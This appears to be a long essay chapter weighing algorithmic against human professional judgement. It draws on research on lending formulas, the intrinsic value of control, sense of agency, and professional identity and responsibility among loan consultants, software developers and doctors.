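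In relative terms, the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. In the presentation, the underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%, and the machine's were 2.7 percentage points more profitable, with a probability of default 1.6 points lower. The machine also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest. Its higher rates probably explain some of the extra profit, but they can't easily explain the lower defaults, since loans with higher rates are usually harder to repay. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and the profit figures cover only loans that were made, so they don't show how much business was lost because of the higher rates.

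Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. (A complex loan here is one whose default is hard to predict.) Defenders of discretion would have hoped for the reverse, because judgement should help most in hard cases. However, this lender bought its loans from dealers, so its underwriters probably never met the borrowers and had little of the soft information that the baker's loan officer gets from talking to him.

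The gap was also large where the underwriters' interests differed from their employer's. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for loans to high-risk borrowers that exceeded 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the bidding therefore had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below that line, where she could still offer an attractive rate. Underwriters seem to have done this, since their borrowers just below 125% were riskier and their rates lower. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans and profitability 7.5 points higher, compared with a profitability gap of 2.7 points overall.

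A formula removes some conflicts of interest, such as an expert's wish to win an auction, but not all of them. The same presentation cites research by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to manipulate hard information to get applications approved. If loan officers can manipulate hard information, they can more easily manipulate a rating of someone's honesty. The more a formula relies on experts' impressions, the more important it is that those experts have no stake in the result.

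### Aims, equal treatment and audit

The experiment measured success mostly by the lender's profit, and borrowers who paid higher rates might judge the results differently. Advocates reply that if a formula leaves out an aim, people should add it.

Dawes gives an example from Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Each side had hired ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should do. They said it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each aim, and the psychologists weighted the aims equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The winning bullet was better than the existing one on all three aims, and the city adopted it. This worked because the aims were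 few and people could name them in advance. But the loan officer may not realise that a customer's loyalty matters until the baker is sitting in front of her.

Another argument for a formula is equal treatment. It gives two people with the same recorded facts the same answer, which A and C could not count on from the officer in the example. Dawes thought that even well-meant exceptions could be unfair. If a committee admits a low-scoring applicant for some special talent, it must reject someone with a higher score, whose own talents it may never have looked for. Kuncel and colleagues note that organisations concerned with equal-opportunity law use fixed weights to avoid accusations of treating applicants differently.

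But a formula can also be consistently unfair. Studies of hiring often use supervisors' ratings to measure job performance. If supervisors underrate some group of workers, a formula fitted to those ratings may mark down every applicant from that group, and it will look more accurate for doing so because its scores are checked against the same ratings. Weighting the inputs equally avoids fitting the formula to this bias, but it doesn't help if the inputs are biased too.

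Another weakness of formulas is that they lack repayment data on refused loan applicants. Experts learn from the same incomplete record, and they can also make their own predictions come true. Dawes describes a waiter who decides that a table will tip badly, neglects it and gets the small tip he expected.

Formulas are at least easier to audit than human judgment. A bank can rerun a formula on old files, or change a single fact and see whether the answer changes, but it can't do that with an officer's past decision. This can also count against a formula, because its mistakes are easy to see. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better. An audit also requires access to the formula, which SCHUFA refused to give the woman who wanted to know how it had weighted her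 data.

Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) report that practitioners and policymakers in hiring and education seldom use mechanical rules, despite robust evidence that these match or outperform holistic judgement. In 1970 Dawes proposed a points system to his university's fellowship committee, which had to decide how to divide cuts between departments. The committee replied that "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later it adopted such a system because it realised it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

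## The case that control is valued for its own sake

Suppose the bank could prove to the loan officer that she and its software make equally good decisions. If she would still give something up to make the decisions herself, she values control for its own sake. Economists call this intrinsic value. Control has instrumental value when it leads to something else she wants, such as a better loan or an offer that suits her. The control premium is the expected gain a person gives up to decide personally.

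Ordinary behaviour seldom shows whether people value control for its own sake. A manager who never delegates may distrust her deputies, overrate herself or dislike uncertainty, and an observer could mistake any of these for a love of control. Surveys are ambiguous in the same way, because people who say that autonomy matters to them may be thinking of its benefits. An experiment can isolate the value of control itself only if it removes those benefits or measures them separately.

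### A threshold and two lotteries

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment with students in Zurich. In the first part, a principal starts with the right to decide and can pass it to an agent. Whoever decides picks one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100. The effort level is the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and it costs the decider points. Both players gain from success, but in most rounds each earns more from a different project.

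The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide, without knowing what effort he has chosen. If he has chosen at least that much, he decides, and otherwise she does. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. If she names a higher number, she could keep a decision she would rather have handed over, and if she names a lower one, she could hand over a decision she would rather have kept. Because she sets a threshold and doesn't have to guess what he will do, her choice doesn't depend on how much she trusts him.

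At the threshold, keeping control and giving it up are equally attractive to her. Each also amounts to a lottery, meaning a set of possible payoffs with known chances. So:

value of her own lottery + value of deciding = value of the agent's lottery

The second part of the experiment measured how much each principal valued the two lotteries from each round. The computer turned her choices over ten rounds into 20 lotteries and showed them to her in random order, without mentioning principals, agents or the earlier game. For each lottery, she stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. The computer then drew a payment at random. If it was at least as large as her figure, she received it, and if not, she played the lottery, so she had no reason to misstate her figure. If deciding had no value of its own, she would state the same figure for both lotteries from a round.

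In one round, the principal earns 220 points if her favourite project succeeds and 190 if the agent's favourite succeeds. Failure pays 100. An effort of E costs the decider E²/100 points.

If the principal decides and puts in effort E, she can expect 100 + 1.2E − E²/100 points, which is highest when E is 60. If the agent decides and puts in effort e, she pays nothing and can expect 100 + 0.9e points.

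| Who decides | Her payoff from success | Her payoff from failure | Chance of success | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, effort 60 | 184 | 64 | 60% | 136 |
| Agent, effort 40 | 190 | 100 | 40% | 136 |
| Agent, effort 60 | 190 | 100 | 60% | 154 |

A principal who cares only about expected points should therefore let the agent decide if his effort is at least 40. Suppose she requires at least 60 instead. She then values 136 points with control as much as 154 points without it, a control premium of 18 points, or about 13%.

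This calculation assumes that she is neutral about risk. A cautious principal might value the two lotteries at 120 and 145 points, which would make her premium 25 points. The second part of the experiment measures how much she actually values each lottery. The lotteries also include a payoff for another participant, so generosity or envy affects both parts in the same way.

On average, the 69 principals priced the agent's lotteries 16.7% higher than their own, and 83% of them showed a positive premium. The premium appeared in all ten rounds and roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled. The gap shrinks to 7.1% when measured in expected points rather than stated prices, so it is more certain that a premium exists than how large it is.

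Bartling and colleagues also tested whether people simply thought their own involvement would bring them luck. They let the principals pay to roll the dice that settled the outcomes, and 91% would pay nothing. The principals were apparently willing to pay to decide what to attempt, but not to roll the dice themselves.

### People who know they are paying

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also separately estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

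Participants in such experiments might not notice what control costs them. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) examined this using a task that nobody could be good at. Fifty people chose between pairs of coloured shapes. A correct choice earned £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others, but the correct answer was random, so each person could expect to win £5 on average in a round with a prize. After practising, they could hand each choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee were shown on screen. An algorithm that was right 80% of the time and charged nothing would win them £8 on average in a round with a prize.

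When participants could win money, the average participant became indifferent only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, which implies a premium of £3.15. Participants thought they were right about 57% of the time, and allowing for this overconfidence lowers the premium to £2.50. The premium was about as large when they could only lose money, although one might expect people to want someone else to take the blame for a loss. Participants kept the choice in nearly half the rounds when the algorithm offered better value, and gave it up in only 5% of the rounds when it offered worse.

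Afterwards, participants estimated how often they had made the right decision about whether to delegate, and on average their estimates were accurate. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were paying to choose. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because people can know how often they decide wrongly without knowing whether they delegate too much or too little. But participants saw the success rates and fees in every round, so they could hardly have missed that they were turning down better odds.

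### What people are paying for

A premium could reflect several motives. The loan officer may dislike having another person decide for her, in which case she would object to a veto from a colleague but not from software. She may enjoy having power over the baker. Or she may want to carry out her own decision, whether or not anyone else is involved. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) call these motives independence, power and self-reliance, and separate them by changing the agent in the game that Bartling and colleagues designed.

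Some principals in France and Japan faced a human agent, and others faced a bot, a simple program that always picked its own favourite project and chose its effort at random. A third group faced a bot that played on behalf of a person who had no say. A principal facing only the bot has nobody to be independent of or to have power over, so any premium must come from self-reliance. Adding a passive person introduces power as a possible motive, and replacing the bot with a human agent introduces independence. Subtracting one premium from another gives an estimate of each motive.

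| Motive | Estimate | France (points) | Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Premium with the bot alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | Change when the bot plays for a person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | Further change when a person decides | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Self-reliance was the only motive with a clearly positive effect in either country. The negative figures for Japan are only weakly significant. "Self-reliance" is a label for whatever is left when no other person is involved, so it could include attachment to a plan one has just made or some confusion about a demanding game. Ferreira and colleagues ran extra treatments to check whether people were merely avoiding the bot's randomness, and found no sign of it.

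People will also pay to keep an option that nobody else would get if they lost it. In Korting (2019), *Taking a Load Off*, participants earned a dollar for each word they found in a grid and could buy extra time. Some contracts carried a risk of losing this option. Participants valued keeping it at 9% to 32% more than it was worth in the task, and the premium rose almost in proportion to the probability of losing it. If professionals react similarly, a bank that automates a tenth of an officer's files should meet much less resistance than one that automates them all.

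Some people would rather not choose, though average results can obscure this. To identify them, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, offered each participant a fixed lottery with an expected value of 1,350 points and adjusted a riskier one until she found the two equally good. Then they asked what she would pay to pick one of the two herself instead of letting another participant pick for her. Because she liked both equally, picking for herself could not get her a lottery she preferred.

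Of 1,422 people recruited online, 53.8% would pay to choose, and they offered 14% of the lottery's expected value on average. Another 19.1% would pay nothing. The remaining 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose, and offered an average of 9%. Carelessness doesn't explain this minority, since 22% of the participants with the most consistent answers also paid to avoid choosing. The average premium across all participants was 5%, well below the figure from Zurich, perhaps because this method does more to exclude other motives.

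The average premium fell by half when a coin toss, rather than another person, would make the choice. This suggests that some people mind being subject to another person's choice, a motive that Ferreira and colleagues did not find. But participants in the delegation game gave up a plan they had already worked out, including a project and an effort level, while those in Freundt and colleagues' experiment gave up only a choice between two things they liked equally. Self-reliance may matter more when there is a plan to carry out, as there usually is in professional work.

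### Human and machine delegates

In these experiments, the premium appeared even when the rival was an algorithm or bot rather than a person. But a bot that chooses at random is a poor stand-in for a capable AI system, and neither Ferreira and colleagues nor Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared a skilled machine with an equally skilled person.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, compared people's willingness to delegate to AI and to humans in two laboratory experiments with money at stake. One was about hiring, which involves judging people, and the other was about forecasting, which is more analytical. The experiments also differed in the kind and number of decisions. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. In both experiments, people delegated too little to either agent, even when they knew the agents performed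 better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

These results count against the view that people keep control mainly because they distrust machines. Suppose, using invented figures, that participants would earn most by delegating every decision, but delegate only 60% when the agent is an AI and 50% when it is a human. A special distrust of machines can't explain why they hold back 40% from the AI, because they hold back even more from a person. Something common to both cases must account for much of it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that this is a general preference for autonomy, and that what researchers call algorithm aversion may owe more to it than to distrust of AI. But overconfidence, or doubt about the experimenters' description of the agents' performance, would also apply to both agents, so the comparison is stronger evidence against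 the distrust explanation than for a preference for autonomy.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, report that participants delegated a moral decision more often to an AI than to a person, even though moral decisions might seem the ones where people would be most likely to insist on a human. Their two experiments included 5,639 people in total.

A research summary on TWI Kreuzlingen's page *trust in interactions with ai systems* describes an experiment on choices between lotteries, in which most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected value. Noticeably fewer would delegate to one designed to predict their own choice from their earlier ones. If people valued every act of choosing, they should have resisted both algorithms. Perhaps they don't mind handing over a calculation whose aim they understand and accept, but do mind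 having a system predict what they want. If so, the loan officer might gladly let software compute the baker's risk but object if it predicted her verdict and issued it for her.

### The sense of agency

Researchers measure the premium on control by what people give up before a decision. Psychologists also study the sense of agency, which is the feeling, while acting, of causing an outcome through one's own action. A loan officer can lose this feeling without losing any authority, for example if she clicks "approve" on a finished file and feels that she has only let it through.

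*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) presents a 22-item questionnaire for measuring this experience in clinicians. Fregosi and colleagues wrote it because they knew of no validated one for medical decisions. It covers influence (whether the system seemed to steer the user), ownership (whether the decision felt like the user's own) and responsibility (whether the user felt accountable for the result). A person can feel one of these without the others. For example, a loan officer who clicks "approve" may accept full responsibility for a loan that doesn't feel like her decision. The researchers planned to use the questionnaire to compare a system that recommends one diagnosis with systems that argue for competing ones, and were still collecting data when they published the design.

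Ratings depend on how well people can report their experience and on what they think they ought to say. A less direct measure is how long people think passes between pressing a key and hearing a tone shortly afterwards. They judge the interval to be shorter if they moved deliberately than if the movement was involuntary. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and many treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

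Berberian and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied both measures to participants supervising a simulated aircraft under several autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more of the work, participants judged the interval between their action and its result to be longer and reported feeling less in control. This agreement between the measures makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answer the experimenters expected.

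Later work has made the timing measure harder to interpret. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt, and found binding of the same size when participants had not acted intentionally. The shortened interval may therefore reflect a perceived link between cause and effect rather than authorship. If so, the ratings are the better evidence that automation weakens the sense of agency. In any case, a measure based on fractions of a second is of little use for studying a loan decision that takes an afternoon, and questionnaires seem the only practical choice for most professional work.

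### Autonomy, competence and motivation

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, offers a reason to care about these feelings. According to the theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to thrive. Autonomy means acting for reasons one endorses and not under someone else's control. Competence means being effective at what one does, and relatedness means connection with other people.

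On this account, taking advice doesn't reduce autonomy. If the officer agrees with the software's reasons for refusing the baker a loan, the decision can still be fully her own. Software can also affect autonomy and competence differently. Good software may help her make better loans while leaving her unsure what she contributed to them.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) proposes a version of autonomy for particular fields of skill. It consists of competence, meaning the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and the capacity to form one's own values about the work. A loan officer who works from default scores for ten years may lose some of that capacity without ever being overruled, because she may come to think that default is the only thing worth asking about a borrower.

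Evidence on motivation after AI-assisted work is thin and points in two directions. *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with short office tasks such as drafting emails. People who did one task with AI and the next one alone felt more in control during the second, which fits the idea that the AI had reduced their autonomy. But they were also less motivated and more bored, so regaining control didn't make the work more attractive. The tasks took only a few minutes, so the results can't show how a doctor would feel after a year of approving drafts.

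It is also unclear whether the control premium measures the need for autonomy that Deci and Ryan describe. Freundt and colleagues gave 791 of their participants a standard scale of autonomous functioning from self-determination theory and four other measures of control and self-belief. None of the five measures was meaningfully related to how much people would pay to choose. The results needn't match, because the scales mostly measure how much autonomy people think they have, while the experiment measures how much they will pay for more. Still, citing the premium as proof of a basic psychological need goes beyond the data.

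### From students to professionals

Most participants in the premium experiments were students or online volunteers, playing for small sums of their own money. None of these experiments measured the premium among doctors, judges or loan officers, and there are reasons it could be larger or smaller for them.

People who want control may choose careers that offer it. Bartling and colleagues cite research showing that entrepreneurs and scientists accept lower earnings than they could get elsewhere, possibly in exchange for independence. Freundt and colleagues caution that such pay gaps may have other, unmeasured causes. Professionals may also have a reason to value control that a student playing a game lacks, if they see making decisions as part of their job.

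However, professionals make many decisions, and Freundt and colleagues point out that autonomy may be like other goods, which people value less the more they have. The experiments measure how much people value one more choice when they have made a few that day. An officer who already has sixty files to decide may place no value on deciding another, or may prefer to give it up.

The largest difference is that professionals decide mainly for other people. In the Zurich experiment, the premium on control was smaller when the principal's and agent's interests conflicted more sharply. Bartling and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people dislike deciding at someone else's expense, and mention earlier evidence that some people hand over a choice between a fair and an unfair outcome even when they gain nothing by it. A loan officer might enjoy approving the baker's loan and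 be relieved to let the software refuse it. If so, the cases she most wants to decide may not be the ones where her judgement is most useful.

The finding that the premium grows with the stakes is also hard to apply to the loan officer, because participants who turned down a better algorithm lost their own money. An $80,000 loan matters a great deal to the baker, but the officer's salary is the same whichever way she decides. If she overrides good advice for the satisfaction of deciding, the bank or the borrower bears the loss, so she may exercise more control than she would pay for herself.

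### Who should pay for the premium

An employer can have good reason to give an employee the final say even when it leads to worse decisions. Suppose that letting a loan officer overrule the software costs the bank $2,000 a year in worse loans, and that she would accept $3,000 less in salary to have that authority. If the bank gives it to her and cuts her salary by $2,500, both are better off by $500. If she would give up only $1,000, the bank should let the software decide and pay her the full salary. Aghion and Tirole make the general point that authority over a decision makes a job more attractive, so the employer can offer lower pay.

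Giving workers control may also pay for itself by making them try harder. Tontrup and Sprigman (2019), in *Bias-Self-Management*, report that autonomy raised their subjects' performance even after they separated out the benefit of letting workers choose conditions that suited them. This gives some support to the claim that authority itself increases effort, which Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters could not test. But an employer who pays to give everyone the final say will spend some of that money on people who don't want it. If professionals resemble the online volunteers, about a quarter would rather have someone else choose, and letting staff opt in would cost less.

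The premium may also not be a benefit at all. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that choosing feels rewarding because the things people choose for themselves usually suit them better, and because people learn from the results of their own actions. If so, the feeling is a rule of thumb that works well until a better adviser is available. An employer doesn't need to settle this, because staff who want control will ask for compensation when they lose it, whatever their reason for wanting it. The question matters more to a regulator or a public hospital that has to decide whether professionals' satisfaction should count against other people's losses.

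If a doctor's wish to decide leads to more wrong diagnoses, the patient bears the harm, gets nothing in return and, unlike an employer, cannot reduce the doctor's salary. The premium the doctor places on control does not by itself justify that harm. Patients may, however, have their own preference about who decides. In an experiment by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, workers chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and a competitor for a job. In the basic version, they chose the manager more often. A patient with the same preference can reasonably accept a less accurate human decision, provided someone tells her how much accuracy she is giving up.

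## The case from professional identity and responsibility

The loan officer may want to decide the baker's case even if being in control gives her no satisfaction. She may think that judging applications is what makes her a loan officer, and that someone who types in data and reads out a computer's answer has a different job. Such a belief is part of her professional identity, which is a person's understanding of what makes them a member of their profession. A related argument, from responsibility, is that if the bank treats the baker badly, he should be able to find someone who made the decision and can answer for it.

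Two sociologists help explain why judgement matters to professions. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott divides professional work into diagnosing a problem, inferring what to do about it and treating it. Inference matters most when the diagnosis doesn't dictate the treatment. Work that needs little inference is easy to hand to another occupation, so a profession that stops inferring may lose its claim to the work. In *Professionalism* (2001), Eliot Freidson contrasts professions with work that customers control through the market or managers control through rules. Professionals control their own work, supposedly because it takes too much discretion for outsiders to specify. These accounts describe how professions keep their standing, but they don't show that clients do better when a professional decides.

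### Where software developers draw the line

Choudhuri and colleagues used their five-level scale to find out how much automation developers at Microsoft would accept, and whether this was related to their professional identity. They emailed a random sample of 8,000 developers, stratified by role, team and region, and 1,193 replied (14.9%). The researchers discarded incomplete and careless replies, those from people with no AI experience, and 412 whose written answers had too little content to classify. That left 448 developers, about 6% of those invited.

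Each developer rated the tasks in two or three areas of their work by how important each task was, how far they identified with it and enjoyed it, how accountable they felt for the result, and how much mental effort it demanded. They also wrote about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers split these written answers by task into 1,535 responses. Three language models from different companies then used fixed rules to code each response with the highest level of automation the developer would tolerate, and a majority vote settled any disagreements. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 developers, and their codes closely matched the models' codes.

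The median response was level 3, at which AI produces the work but a person must approve it before it takes effect. In 74% of responses, developers accepted no more than level 3. In 10% they accepted level 4, which gives a person an optional veto, and in 16% they accepted full automation. The median was level 2 for design and planning, and for a mixed group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. Developers were more willing to hand over testing and security scans.

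The table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary changed when a developer rated a task one standard deviation higher. A figure below 1 means developers were less willing to let AI cross it, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Rating of the task | Action boundary (AI produces the work) | Decision boundary (AI decides by default) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.89 | 0.78* |
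| Accountability | 0.82* | 0.91 |
| Mental demand | 0.97 | 1.20* |
| Importance | 0.95 | 1.05 |

These effects are small. Suppose a developer has a 26% chance of letting AI decide by default on a task, the overall share in the survey. If she identified with the task one standard deviation more strongly, her chance would fall to about 22%. A developer with a 50% chance of letting AI produce the work would have a 45% chance if she felt one standard deviation more accountable for it. The ratings, the type of task and the developers' recorded traits together explained only 7% of the variation in accepted levels. Stable differences between developers that the ratings did not capture explained about 42%.

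Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability affects whether developers let AI produce the work, while identity affects whether they let it decide. Their figures support this contrast only weakly. The plausible range for identity's effect is 0.74 to 1.07 at the action boundary and 0.64 to 0.95 at the decision boundary, so the effect could be the same at both.

All the developers work for one company that is keen on AI, and they reported what they would accept rather than what they did. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply and to write enough for the researchers to classify. The identity rating also includes enjoyment, so the survey can't fully separate professional identity from a taste for the work. One developer, for example, wanted to keep writing code "because I enjoy coding", which could describe who he is or just what he likes doing.

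### Loan consultants who could not overrule the system

The developers at Microsoft were describing where they would like to draw the line, but the loan consultants interviewed for *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) had no such choice. Their employer, a large German banking group, had introduced a system for private loans of up to $100,000, called CleverLoan in the paper. Early versions made recommendations that consultants could ignore. From 2017 the system approved or refused each loan and set the terms by itself, which is full automation on the five-level scale. Customers might not have noticed, because they still sat across a desk from a consultant, but the consultant only entered the data and announced the result.

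Strich and colleagues interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the system's supplier. Consultants who had granted loans before CleverLoan said they had been problem solvers and "creative artists", and one compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor. After its introduction, they felt like data entry assistants. Management had not planned to lay them off, so their main loss was the role itself.

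They tried to rebuild it in several ways. Some turned to advice that the system did not give. For example, when CleverLoan showed that a customer had applied for a loan elsewhere, they would invite the customer in and offer to combine the debts. Others concentrated on selling savings plans and insurance. Many stressed that they could explain a refusal much better than their newer colleagues could.

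Some consultants cheated. The system usually refused people who had only recently moved to Germany, but it did not check how long they had lived there, so a consultant could turn a refusal into an approval by changing one year to two. One said he might do this for a customer who seemed nice, perhaps partly "to get back a certain capability". The supplier introduced software to detect such changes and intervened when it found a cluster of them in one branch, but it usually let isolated cases pass.

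A second group of consultants, who had come from the front desk or were new to lending, could do the job only because CleverLoan made the decisions, and they liked this arrangement. When a customer objected to a refusal, they could point to the screen, and one remarked that "you can't actually make mistakes". The experienced consultants felt demoted while this group felt promoted, even though both had the same job description and did the same tasks, so their feelings must have depended on what they had done before. The experienced consultants had also lost rank relative to people with much less training.

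The distress of people who lose discretion is a weak basis for defending it, because the distress may not last. In twenty years the bank may employ nobody who remembers granting a loan, but if customers lost something when the consultants stopped deciding, they will still be without it. The stronger argument is therefore about what professional identity does for clients. The bank's experience is discouraging on that point, because it had blamed its high default rate on consultants' inconsistent judgements, and defaults fell after CleverLoan took over. However, Strich and colleagues give no figures or comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

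### Keeping the signature and losing the role

In radiation oncology, staff kept the authority that the loan consultants lost, but many still came to fear a similar loss. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) covers a hospital system with five sites in North America during its first year with an AI planning tool, called RadPlan in the paper. The tool drafts a plan for delivering radiation to a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and staff review and adjust it. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants were radiation oncologists, medical physicists, hospital administrators and dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans.

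By the usual measures the tool was a success. Planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to work out three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's looked good enough. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." (Some staff also said that they had become slower at planning by hand, though the researchers tested this only informally.)

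Early on, participants called the tool a teammate or an assistant. Later they worried about becoming "AI babysitters" and "button-pushers", and one dreaded reaching the point where "I'm just there to sign off". Ehsan and colleagues report that participants feared being "hollowed out" rather than replaced, meaning they would keep their jobs but the work would mean less to them. One physicist thought administrators might start to see clinicians as expensive supervisors for the AI, although this did not happen during the study.

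The study is good evidence that formal authority alone does not preserve a sense of being a professional. It is weaker evidence about how common the fear is or what caused it, because there was no comparison hospital, many clinicians already thought AI would sideline or replace them, and the workshops repeatedly gave them chances to discuss its effects. The study also did not track patient outcomes.

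An experiment with a different medical system suggests that requiring a signature can make doctors feel more threatened. Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 292 medical students and physicians descriptions of an AI system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants who read that they would have to sign for decisions based on the system saw it as a greater threat to their professional identity. Explanations of the system's output increased trust, which slightly reduced the sense of threat, but they also had a larger direct effect that increased it. Perhaps participants saw a system that shows its reasoning as more of a rival. Most of them were students, and all were reacting to a written scenario, but their responses fit what the oncology staff said. Doctors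 may value responsibility for their own judgements and still not want to be held responsible for a machine's.

### Answering for the decision

The argument from responsibility is more ambitious because it rests on what doctors owe patients rather than on how doctors feel. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make it in an October 2026 commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they argue that doctors must own the decision about treatment however accurate the diagnosis becomes.

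The argument from professional responsibility starts from the difference between finding out what a patient has and deciding what to do about it. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but choosing a treatment means deciding which risks this patient should accept, and that depends on her goals and circumstances. Guidelines come from trials whose participants often differ from her. Good doctors therefore depart from the technically correct answer fairly often, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

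Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors make better decisions when they have to answer for them. A doctor who knows she will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and if she expects to see the patient again, she also thinks about how to preserve their relationship if things go badly. They add that she truly owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, an oncologist who approves a plan in one click can be blamed for it but has not taken responsibility for it.

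The claim about better decisions is partly empirical and has some support. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research on accountability in which people who expected to answer for a decision reasoned more carefully and self-critically, while those who learned this only afterwards tended to defend what they had done. But having something to lose can distort a decision. Ackerhans and colleagues mention that doctors who fear legal action may take precautions that the patient doesn't need. This may be why the emergency doctors needlessly admitted so many patients with gastrointestinal bleeding.

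It is also unclear why whoever answers for a decision has to make it. A hospital could accept liability for an AI system's treatment decisions, compensate patients it harmed and dismiss the managers who chose it. The hospital would then have a lot to lose and a strong reason to test the system. Parsons and Rodman could reply that a hospital's lawyers can't work out with a patient beforehand which risks she is willing to take. That is true, but if the right treatment depends on the patient's own goals, the patient is the obvious person to make the final decision. The doctor is then claiming that she helps patients choose better than an AI system would, which someone could test.

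The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, takes a similar position to Parsons and Rodman. Its *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists clinical judgement among five core responsibilities that define the profession and that the AMA expects to endure. The framework's objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", as quoted by the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2026). This position is easier to defend than a claim to all medical work, but it leaves the doctors' own association to decide which parts are the core.

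### Whether clients and colleagues reward a human decision

If human responsibility is worth something to clients, they may respond differently to advice when a person stands behind it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at two branches of a large German savings bank in 2021. In the first stage, 27 bankers assessed personal loans as investments for the bank's customers. Each banker saw an AI model's rating of the risk and then made the final recommendation. The bankers' recommendations differed from the model's in 30% of cases but were about as accurate. (They were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance.)

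In the second stage, customers visiting the branches got €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and a lottery determined whose choices would pay out. The customers decided, received advice and then decided again. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a banker working with one. A third group got the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker. The analysis covers 130 customers.

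Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to end up following the advice if a banker had worked on it with the AI than if it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans. Customers only read a description of their adviser, so a warm manner or a long acquaintance can't explain the effect. The advice they saw was the most common verdict among the bankers who had rated each loan.

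Customers may have thought that a banker would improve the advice. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in an online experiment that gave everyone identical advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it more often when a banker was involved (71% of the time, compared with 65%), and their earlier beliefs about accuracy did not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it mainly to emotional trust.

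This trust benefited customers in the field experiment because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final payoffs were 45% higher with a banker involved, but that figure comes from a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to losing everything. If a default wiped out the whole €100, avoiding one such loss in every twelve decisions would produce the same figure but be worth only about €8 per decision. The larger problem, as the researchers warn, is that the same trust would have cost customers money if the advice had been bad. Clients' preference for a human decision gives a bank a commercial reason to keep bankers involved, but it doesn't show that bankers add anything to the decision.

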